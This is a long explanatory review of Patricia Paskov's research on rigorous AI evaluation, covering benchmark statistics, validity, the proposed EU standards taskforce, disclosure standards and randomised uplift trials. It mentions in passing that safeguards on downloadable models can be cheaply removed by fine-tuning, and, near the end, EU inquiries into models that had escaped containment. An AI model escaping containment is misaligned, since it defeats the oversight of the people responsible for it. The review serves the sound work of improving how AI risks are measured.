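# Patricia Paskov's case for a rigorous science of AI evaluation

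## The 2024 diagnosis: evaluations used for decisions they could not yet support

Patricia Paskov is an economist by training who studies how researchers test advanced AI systems and how far the results can be relied on. RAND, the American research organisation where she did much of this work, lists her degrees as a bachelor's in applied economics from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a master's from the Barcelona Graduate School of Economics and a research master's from the European University Institute. Earlier in her career she built machine learning models at the publisher Condé Nast. She also designed and managed large randomised trials on financial inclusion, mental health, education and local governance with the World Bank and Innovations for Poverty Action, a non-profit that runs field experiments. According to MATS's profile *Patricia Paskov (Trish)*, she is now Director of Standards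 at AVERI, an institute that works on independent AI audits, as well as an adjunct researcher at RAND and a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. She has also been a doctoral candidate in engineering science at Oxford since autumn 2026, which she describes as part-time in Foresight Institute's *Patricia Paskov*.

Paskov studies AI evaluations, which are empirical tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. Since 2024 she and various co-authors have argued that companies and governments based decisions on these tests before anyone had agreed how to run them properly. Paskov, Berglund, Everett Smith and Lisa Soder first made this argument in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper from November 2024. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, the EU AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The paper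 draws on existing literature, current policy and its authors' expertise, and reports no new experiments.

### What the tests are, and what came to hang on them

Three kinds of test matter most here. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers measure and compare models. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find inputs that make it misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability. A human uplift study, usually a randomised trial, measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. For example, it might test whether novices with a chatbot get further with a laboratory protocol than novices with only a search engine. Paskov and colleagues treat the results of these tests as proxies for a model's capability (what it *could* do in the world) and its alignment (what it *would* do), neither of which anyone can observe before release.

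That is also why rule-makers find evaluations attractive. To hold back a dangerous model before it causes harm, a company needs some fact about the model to act on, and a test result is one of the few available. By 2024 the large developers had based their safety policies on evaluations. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, evaluation results determined a model's "AI Safety Level", which determined the safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability levels at which mitigations would start, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied scores to decisions about deployment and security. In spring 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess whether their models had crossed them.

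The EU went further and wrote evaluations into law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that present systemic risk, and when Paskov and colleagues wrote, no other jurisdiction had the power to demand this. The EU's AI Office had not yet settled the procedures, but they expected that a bad result might plausibly lead to a demand for more information under Article 91, a request for mitigations or withdrawal from the market under Article 93, and in extreme cases a fine under Article 101. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), a post by a group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, had warned that January that a decision against deployment could cost a company enough for it to go to court and challenge the test itself.

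### Four things to ask of an evaluation

Paskov and colleagues ask for four qualities, which they offer as a starting point for discussion and not as a definitive list.

**Internal validity** is the degree to which a result is true within the test setting and not produced by flaws in the method. The 2024 paper finds that evaluations often lack it because of confounding variables, measurement error and weak statistics. Its main evidence is that scores change when evaluators reword or reformat a question, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the wording. The paper does not quantify these effects, but Apollo Research had collected some measurements. One team found that small changes in prompt formatting could shift the accuracy of open models by 76 points in the worst case, and Anthropic reported shifts of about 5 points from changes as slight as writing (1) for (A). The smaller shift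 is arguably more worrying, because developers advertise 5-point differences between models.

Scores also vary when the same test is repeated unchanged. Paskov and colleagues cite the evaluations researcher Kamilė Lukošiūtė, who ran GPQA ten times with prompts that told the model to reason step by step, and got noisy results. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of advanced science questions. Paskov and colleagues propose that evaluators specify their hypothesis tests, sample sizes, random seeds and statistical power, disclose the settings of the test environment, randomise the order of questions, and show that the test questions did not leak into the model's training data.

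An invented example shows what noise does to a decision. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 independent questions correctly, a score of 70%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones and asks how far the measured score is likely to sit from the score on the whole supply. For right-or-wrong questions the standard error is

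$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

or about 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, about 6 points, so it runs from roughly 64% to 76%. If a safety policy called for extra safeguards at 75%, this test could not establish that the model was below the line.

Comparing two models is harder still. To tell a true 70% from a true 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's "power"), an evaluator needs

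$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

questions per model if the two samples are independent. The number usually falls if both models answer the same questions, because a hard question then drags down both scores and part of the luck cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, about 625 questions would do.

Real tests are often much smaller than this. GPQA-Diamond, the most widely used version of GPQA, has 198 questions. Under Miller's assumptions about question difficulty, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of 13.2 points or more when each model answers each question once. With ten answers per question, the threshold falls to 7.5 points. Further repetition helps little, because it reduces only the randomness in a model's answers, not the luck of which 198 questions are in the test. Miller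 advises anyone writing a new test to include at least 1,000 questions, but his calculation assumes that evaluators can read off the exact probability of a right answer. With single right-or-wrong attempts, at the noise level he assumes elsewhere in the paper, the test would need about four times as many questions.

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. When a test asks several questions about the same passage of text, the true standard error can be far larger. On the reading test DROP, Miller measured 1.34 points where the simple formula gave 0.44. The formulas also don't account for systematic error. If the wording of a prompt lowers a model's score by five points, ten thousand questions with the same wording will give a precise score that is still about five points too low.

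**External validity** is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and times. The 2024 paper makes two complaints about it. One concerns elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. These choices change results considerably, yet no protocol specified which to use or how to document them. A weak result might therefore mean that the evaluator made too little effort to bring out the model's abilities, rather than that the model lacked them.

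Paskov and colleagues' other complaint is that many results are poor proxies for real risk, and their example is Meta's Llama 3. Meta tested how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content, but not what happened once someone had removed the safeguards, which a user can do cheaply by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further). Meta had released the model for download, so anyone intent on misuse had no reason to keep the version that Meta tested. The evidence they cite for cheap removal is an experiment on Llama 2, the previous generation, so they are inferring that Llama 3 has the same weakness. That inference seems safe. Llama 3 is also the best example in the paper, because better statistics would not have helped. Meta could have measured the refusal rate perfectly and still learned very little about the danger.

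The proposed practices follow from this. Evaluators should define the risk before they measure it and involve experts from the relevant field. They should try hard to elicit the model's capabilities, including by fine-tuning it and using attacks that rely on access to its inner workings. They should also record how the test conditions differ from real-world conditions. For red-teaming, the record should include how they found and vetted the experts and how much access those experts had.

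The paper treats construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, as part of external validity. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, instead follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who put external validity inside construct validity. The distinction matters because a test can fail to measure its target even in the setting it was designed for. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* gives an example from a competition to build tools that find brain tumours in scans. The organisers needed a measure of safety. A naive rule, that the tool must not mistake normal tissue for a tumour, would have given full marks to a tool that always answered "no tumour". Paskov's later work on randomised trials makes construct validity a separate category.

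**Reproducibility** means getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. This is the least supported part of the diagnosis. Paskov and colleagues write that reproducibility was needed and had received little attention, but they cite no prominent result that failed when repeated. They ask for secure release of the test data and code, the random seeds, the outputs of any random steps, and a full description of hardware, software, elicitation and analysis. Security matters because a benchmark that anyone can read may end up in the next model's training data. They accept that some evaluations cannot meet this standard and ask evaluators to justify the exceptions.

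**Portability** is the ease with which different organisations can run and check the same evaluation. Under the AI Act, the provider, the AI Office, and independent experts acting on the Office's behalf may all test a model, but they can't all use a test that runs only on its author's machines. In 2024 few common frameworks existed. The evaluation group METR had published a standard task format and a platform called Vivaria, and the UK AI Safety Institute had released a tool called Inspect. Paskov and colleagues want software that makes an evaluation close to "plug and play", works with any model, lets evaluators swap elicitation methods, and protects both the developer's and the tester's secrets.

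### Apollo's call, and what its critics added

Apollo Research had argued much of the same case ten months earlier. Its post sorts fields into nascent, maturing and mature, using aviation as the model. Aviation's pioneers were just trying to get off the ground. Informal norms followed between about 1920 and 1950, and after about 1960 there were statistically based safety standards and regulators to enforce them. Apollo thought evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still near the beginning. A science of evals would have to establish whether a test measures the right quantity and how far anyone can trust the result.

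Apollo's argument overlaps heavily with that of Paskov and colleagues and differs mostly in its audience. Apollo addressed researchers and funders and left a list of open problems. Paskov and colleagues addressed a regulator, listed practices it could require for each quality, and proposed an EU taskforce to keep the standards current. Portability fits this regulatory aim because it mostly concerns who can check a result and has little to do with whether the result is true.

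The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), from researchers with a longer history in the subject, applauded Apollo's initiative but raised concerns about "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Burden points to psychology, where researchers have spent decades using test scores to infer abilities they cannot observe. They found that a raw score describes the test as much as the person who takes it. A system that gets 80% is probably better than one that gets 50%, but if every question was trivial, neither is any good. Burden wants evaluators to model the difficulty of each item and estimate the underlying ability, so that the result predicts performance on tasks outside the test. Paskov and colleagues never quite ask for this, but they do borrow definitions from medical research and precedents from the regulation of chemicals and medical devices. A year later, *Paradigms of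 AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) still found the research split into schools that used conflicting terms and overlooked one another's work.

The aviation comparison is also imperfect. A certifier establishes that an aircraft will do something safely under listed conditions of temperature, load and speed, while an evaluator of dangerous capabilities often hopes to show that a model *cannot* do something, whatever prompt it is given. No finite set of prompts proves that, and Apollo itself stressed how often new prompting techniques had overturned earlier estimates of what a model could do. This difference limits the 2024 diagnosis. If evaluators see a model design a working cyberattack, nobody needs a power calculation to act on it. The faults that Paskov and colleagues list are most harmful when a test finds nothing and a developer treats that result as grounds for release.

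### The diagnosis in 2026

Two years later, some items on the list still apply more than others. Models have become less sensitive to wording, at least on simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, describes testing an open OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. With only 198 questions, Epoch could not distinguish that spread from chance, so wording may still have a modest effect, but nothing close to 76 points.

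The problem of poor definitions has proved more persistent. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, published on 30 September 2026, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar write that evaluations of every kind often skip the first step of the scientific method, which is to define what they are testing. One example is a claim about safety in "clinical patient care" that rests almost entirely on tests with electronic medical records. They argue from examples and are introducing their own method to fix the problem, so their paper alone would not establish how common it is. But *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or none, and that slightly under half came with no evidence or argument that they measured it.

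Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, have the same kinds of problems with method as earlier tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Epoch also found that the same open model scored differently depending on which company hosted it, sometimes because answers were truncated. In one case the host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

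More questions and more runs would reduce the noise, but each run of an agent test is expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, careful task selection cuts the cost of agent tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for older question-and-answer tests.

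## Guidance and standards for evaluators, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Paskov and colleagues called for adaptable written standards that would give evaluators agreed methods, and for a permanent body to keep those standards up to date. They thought that written standards could also do harm, because best practice was still changing quickly. Models sometimes gained abilities abruptly, people found new ways to use and misuse them, and benchmark questions leaked into training data. A rule that fixed a particular test or prompting method could stay in force long after it stopped being useful. Evaluators would then spend time on a test that no longer measured much, and have less freedom to try a better one.

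### A taskforce to keep the rules current

The proposed GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce would be a vetted group of independent researchers inside the EU's institutions. It would revise its standards about once a year, or sooner if someone raised a serious alarm.

The AI Act provides for two expert bodies that could host the taskforce. The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, and its duties under Article 68 already include helping to develop evaluation methods. Its members must be independent of the companies that build the models. The Advisory Forum, under Article 67, also admits industry experts and can form sub-groups. The European standards committee, CEN, has a permanent seat on the Forum and a cooperation agreement with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which might help an EU standard spread abroad. Paskov and colleagues don't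 choose between the two bodies. The Panel would give the taskforce more independence, but the Forum would give it more direct experience, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. In either case, the taskforce's members would come from universities, civil society, audit firms, regulators and government, with officials serving in a personal capacity.

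The taskforce would have three duties:

- **Matching risks to tests.** Together with the Scientific Panel, it would maintain a list of systemic risks and describe experiments that would demonstrate each one. This may be the most valuable part of the plan. A list like this might have exposed the gap in Meta's tests of Llama 3 before release.
- **Setting standards.** These would cover tests by developers, the AI Office and outside evaluators. The taskforce would also identify kinds of evaluation for which standards would not improve safety.
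- **Checking evaluators and results.** It would write rules of conduct for outside evaluators, approve them and periodically review their fitness. It would also audit the methods and results of evaluations before and after a model's release, including those of the AI Office itself.

All this depends on cooperation from developers, so an appendix lists what they would have to give the taskforce. They would document their scores, sample questions, the model's responses, the tools it had and the elicitation methods. They would also record the calendar time and staff hours spent on each evaluation, because two months of failed attempts to elicit a dangerous ability are better evidence that a model lacks it than two days. Developers would supply incident reports, forecasts of future capabilities and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

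The taskforce could also ask for extensive access to the model. Depending on the risk, this could include inspecting its inner workings, fine-tuning it, testing a version without safeguards, examining related models and seeing the training data or a description of it. To protect trade secrets, Paskov and colleagues suggest controlled remote access, secure rooms on the developer's premises and enforceable confidentiality agreements.

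### How well the plan meets its own dangers

Paskov and colleagues acknowledge two ways the taskforce could fail. It might not attract good people, because companies pay more and the rules might exclude anyone with ties to industry. It might also move too slowly because of conflict-of-interest checks and the need for consensus. They propose competitive pay and flexible hiring for the first problem, and letting the taskforce write its own procedures for the second.

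These remedies fit poorly with the two bodies proposed to host them. The regulation that governs the Scientific Panel, available on EUR-Lex, ties members' pay to the Commission's rules and requires independence from AI providers. A taskforce inside the Panel would probably face the same constraints. The paper also recommends the two bodies partly because they would give timely access to existing institutions. But the Commission did not appoint members to either one until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), more than eighteen months after the paper appeared.

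Two other dangers are more serious because the taskforce could do damage, not just achieve little. Extra procedure could drive new evaluators out of a field that already has too few, and discourage the rest from trying new methods. Standards could also create a false sense of security, especially since nobody has a good way to measure whether they work. The paper offers no specific remedy for either problem, though regular revision would help a little, as would the power to identify evaluations that standards would not improve. The plan also asks a small group of scarce experts to approve evaluators and audit everyone's results on top of writing good standards, which is hard enough by itself. A narrower taskforce would take less of evaluators' time, and people would be less likely to mistake its existence for proof that someone had checked the models.

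Paskov and colleagues list five other approaches, which could replace the taskforce or work alongside it:

- regulating the harm that AI systems cause rather than the way developers test them
- requiring companies to share more about their systems and internal evaluations
- paying for shared testing infrastructure
- letting a wider community develop standards, for instance through open competitions
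- rewarding people who find risks or vulnerabilities

They don't compare these alternatives with the taskforce. Compulsory information sharing looks like the strongest, because it could provide much of what the appendix describes without a new body. Regulating outcomes is weaker for the worst harms, because it may be too late to act once they have happened.

The authors say the proposal rests on four assumptions: that good standards can improve risk assessment and governance, that standards gain legitimacy and force when the institutions that develop them can also impose them, that a single forum produces better standards than many separate conversations between companies, governments and researchers, and that the benefits exceed the costs. The last assumption is the conclusion the paper needs to establish, but it gives no estimate of either benefits or costs. The authors acknowledge that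 the evidence is sparse and suggest interviews, surveys, forecasts and impact evaluations to test the idea.

### Advice that needed no new institution

In RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), Paskov, Michael Byun, Kevin Wei and Toby Webster collected practices that any evaluator could adopt without waiting for the EU to act. The guide covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of evaluations, with suggestions for benchmarks, human uplift studies and evaluations in general. Its intended readers include developers with duties under the AI Act, outside evaluators, academics and policymakers who have to judge the quality of a test.

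The guide aims for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and no longer lists portability as a goal. It draws on statistics, psychology, economics and biology as well as machine learning. This partly addresses the earlier complaint that newcomers to AI evaluation were reinventing methods that already existed.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe some of the reporting measures in a checklist by Paskov, Byun and their co-authors. Evaluators should register their analysis plan in advance, specify their prompting techniques and computing budget, and give baseline scores for comparison. Advance registration is already common in the social sciences, and a simple calculation shows its value. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally capable models on twenty independent skills, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each. The chance of at least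 one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

An evaluator who reports only the most striking difference is often reporting noise. Registration doesn't make chance differences less likely, but it lets readers see that the evaluator made twenty comparisons. It also makes it harder for a developer to leave out a test that went badly.

McCaslin and colleagues also quote the same team's definition of a human uplift study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses RAND's use of "uplift" but avoids it as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show. Paskov's list of work at RAND also includes a paper she co-wrote on human baselines in model evaluations.

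### Making results easier to check

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests, a narrower problem than the one Paskov and colleagues address. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. Paskov is not an author, though the paper cites her work. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test addresses, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed and what they compared its performance with. They should also state what result would have changed their conclusion, and how long they had to interpret the results before release.

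To test its o3 model, for example, OpenAI adapted an existing benchmark, ProtocolQA, by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score properly without knowing exactly what changed. If publishing details could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer withhold them, show them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could comply in full by describing a poor test well.

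Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, tried to measure how much information was missing from reported evaluation results. They argue that documentation forms have historically been little used, partly because people must fill them in by hand, so they built a tool that assembles records from existing databases. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the distinct results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported a result, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

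Some of this information may exist in the original reports and be missing only from the databases. Even so, the study adds evidence on reproducibility that the 2024 paper lacked. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings could explain many of these differences, but readers can't check this when the settings are missing. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, where Paskov chairs a working group, but she is not an author.

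Paskov's later work finds similar neglect in the testing of open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of these models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices that the paper checked for, and most met none. Paskov and colleagues set this standard themselves, so the result doesn't show that developers broke an agreed rule. It does suggest that the gap they saw in Meta's tests of Llama 3 was not unique to Meta.

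### Guidance from governments

By February 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of practices for automated benchmark tests, for public comment (NIST, 2026). The document became a main source for the first guidance from an international network of government institutes, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) links the guidance to a meeting in Seoul alongside that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

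*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to first define what they want to measure and why. They should then inspect the questions, check whether they have leaked into training data, and make sure the test is neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart. If another model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

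The most useful passage addresses a conflict that calls for "standardised" tests can hide, between giving every model the same prompt and finding out the most each model can do. Evaluators should always grade answers by the same rules, but they needn't always obtain the answers in the same way. An identical prompt can make a comparison look fair and still underestimate a model that responds badly to it, so an evaluator may have to adjust the prompt for each model. The network accepts this, provided the evaluator records each change, the reason for it and its effect on the result.

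The network's guidance leaves out some of the hardest problems, including red-teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also refers readers elsewhere for most of the difficulties with AI agents, though AISI reports that agents will receive particular attention next. For uplift studies, the network refers readers to the 2025 RAND guide. This referral is the clearest sign that Paskov's guidance has reached official bodies, although it does not show that the guide has improved any study.

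### Has the EU built anything like the taskforce?

The EU now has both rules on the quality of evaluations and the power to enforce the AI Act. Its Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must, before releasing a model, prepare a framework that includes the triggers for evaluation and the risks covered. The international network notes that an appendix to the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The same three qualities appear in the RAND guide, but researchers in other fields have used the terms for decades, so the overlap alone does not show that the Code's drafters took them from Paskov.

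According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The details of access have been harder to settle. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, urged the Commission to write specific forms of model access into a draft regulation on its evaluations. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that enforcement started with only 36 staff, so the 2024 worry about scarce talent looks well founded.

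No single EU body has taken on all three of the taskforce's duties. Despite its similar name, the Code's Signatory Taskforce is made up of companies that signed the Code, not independent researchers. The Scientific Panel comes closer because its remit includes advice on evaluation methods, but this work has barely begun. At the Panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists 60 members, including Kamilė Lukošiūtė, whose repeated GPQA runs Paskov and colleagues cited in 2024, but not Paskov herself.

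Other groups do parts of the same job. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied how safety benchmarks could help identify the risks in the Code. A Commission-supported network of evaluators brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies to improve methods. The AI Office is also working on how to vet outside evaluators. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports positive feedback and some concerns, particularly about how to score financial and managerial independence.

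The EU has therefore ended up with something close to the scattered arrangement that Paskov and colleagues expected to work less well than a single forum. It is too early to tell whether they were right, and none of these official accounts credits their proposal. Matching risks to tests still looks neglected. Martino Lena argues that developers partly set their own definitions of safety, decide when an evaluation is conclusive and choose when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose that these are decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

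The AI Office is now considering much deeper access for outside evaluators. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what these evaluators should be able to see, when a company may delay or censor their findings, and who should assess the evaluators.

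## What randomised trials can and cannot show about AI

STREAM and the international network's guidance concentrate on benchmarks, which test a model by itself. A human uplift study tests people, so it comes closer to showing whether access to the model changes what somebody can do, which is what a regulator usually wants to know. One of Paskov's 2026 papers examines how well randomised trials work for AI.

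*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. Paskov and her nine co-authors chose interviews because published accounts of these randomised controlled trials (RCTs) often leave out the compromises and failures. RAND published the first version in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and Paskov's team revised it in May.

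The interviewees discussed 16 studies. Nine had been published, four were under review, and three will probably stay unpublished for security or commercial reasons. All but one were randomised trials. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Six studies dealt mainly with biology, and seven examined, at least in part, whether AI could help an attacker do serious harm.

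The sample of experts is small and lopsided. The team approached 53 people, found through published studies and then referrals. Of the 16 who agreed, 14 worked at American institutions, 13 were men, and ten had worked on only one uplift study. Only one worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations to industry. This is the most serious gap, because developers run some of the trials that inform their own release decisions. The interviews are good evidence that certain problems occur, but weak evidence of how often they spoil a result.

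### How random assignment identifies a cause

People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be keener, more skilled or doing easier work, so a simple comparison of the two groups can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of these differences.

Let $Y_i(1)$ be person $i$'s result with AI and $Y_i(0)$ the same person's result without it. The effect on that person is the difference between the two, but nobody can observe both. A trial gets round this by assigning people at random. The two groups are then alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so each can stand in for the other:

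$$E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)] = E[Y \mid \text{assigned AI}] - E[Y \mid \text{assigned control}].$$

The left side is the average effect, which researchers want. The right side is a difference between two group averages, which they can measure.

The equation depends on conditions that randomisation doesn't guarantee. Everyone given AI has to get the same treatment, the control group has to stay untreated, and one participant's assignment must not affect another's result. The control condition also has to match the alternative the decision-maker is considering, or the trial's estimate may be correct but for a different comparison. A drug trial can usually meet these conditions, because the pill stays the same throughout and the control group can't easily get it. They are harder to meet in a chatbot trial, because the chatbot may change without notice and anyone in the control group with a phone can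 use one.

The March version of the interview study listed ten challenges. The May revision lists nine, with one heading for measurement instead of two. It also rates how far each challenge stems from the nature of language models.

| Challenge | Validity at risk | How specific to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Construct | Familiar, but worse |
| Control conditions | Construct | Familiar, but usual remedies fall short |
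| Changing models | Construct, internal | New |
| Leakage between groups | Internal | Familiar, but usual remedies fall short |
| Users' skill with AI | Internal, external | Familiar, but usual remedies fall short |
| Participants' expectations | Internal, external | Familiar, but usual remedies fall short |
| Recruitment | External | Familiar, but worse |
| Documentation | External | Familiar, but worse |
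| Interpretation | External | Familiar, but worse |

The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement. Still, they count only one of the nine problems as new, which suggests that AI evaluators can borrow a good deal from medicine and economics.

### Tasks, comparisons and moving models

People could misuse AI in many ways, and a trial can test only a few. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. A trial's task may also leave AI no room to help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the laboratory procedure anyway, so the task could hardly show a difference between the groups. The paper concludes that uplift "is not well defined" and recommends starting from an explicit threat model,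 meaning a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. The choice of what to measure should follow from that description.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group uses. Some trials give it internet search, while others give it human experts or older software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants, so an estimate of uplift is "always relative to something". Comparing a new model with no AI shows the total effect of the technology, while comparing it with last year's free models shows what the new one adds. If every new model is compared only with its predecessor, five in a row could each add four points and look harmless, though together they would add twenty. Another interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem.

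The study rates changing models as the only new challenge. Companies alter models, system prompts, safety filters and tools, often without announcing it. One interviewee's team noticed that a model was refusing more requests than before and found that they could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone receives an update at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a product that changes over months. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, they are receiving different treatments and the estimate is hard to interpret. Long, realistic trials are the most vulnerable to these problems.

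### When the control group uses AI

An invented example shows what leakage does. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 40% to 60%, a true effect of 20 points. Everyone in the AI group uses it, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it too, with the same benefit. The control group's success rate becomes

$$0.75 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 60\% = 45\%,$$

and the measured effect falls to 15 points. A smaller effect is also harder to detect. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the clean trial needs about 95 people per group and the contaminated one about 170.

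The 2026 framework *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the 15 points as the main result, because that figure compares the groups exactly as chance assigned them. Researchers can then estimate the effect of using AI by dividing the 15 points by the difference in AI use between the groups. Here the difference is 100% minus 25%, or 75%, and $15 / 0.75$ recovers the 20 points. The correction works only if researchers know how many people cheated, and if group assignment affected results only through use of the AI.

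Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed monitor the control group or lend out restricted laptops. Others offer an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. These measures help researchers estimate how much the control group used AI, but excluding the people who cheated is risky. If those who struggled most were the most likely to cheat, the remaining control group would be unusually able and AI would look less useful than it is. Paying participants for good performance makes the task more like real life, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

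Participants can also undermine a trial by openly refusing the control condition. In an early-2025 trial, METR (2026) found that AI made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025 it began a new trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. AI appeared to cut working time by 18% among returning participants and 4% among new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

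METR considers even these figures unreliable. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimate, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing. Leakage also biases estimates downward. This is dangerous in a trial about misuse, because it makes the risk look smaller than it is.

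### Who takes part, and how well they use AI

The benefit a person gets from AI depends on how well they write prompts, judge the answers and combine the model with other tools. One interviewee expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

Suppose AI adds 30 points for practised users and 10 for beginners. A trial with equal numbers of each would find an average effect of 20 points. If four in five users later become practised, the average effect rises to 26 points, although the model hasn't changed. A trial's result can therefore go out of date when the users change as well as when the model does. Within a trial, if one group happens to have more practised users, the resulting difference can be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

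Researchers can measure participants' skill beforehand and use it to balance the groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, describes an attempt to do this across three groups. Recruitment took a lot of work. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and checking each registrant by hand left 527 usable teams across four fields. Testing whether AI helps one kind of user more than another is even harder, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that it requires a sample about four times as large as measuring an average effect does.

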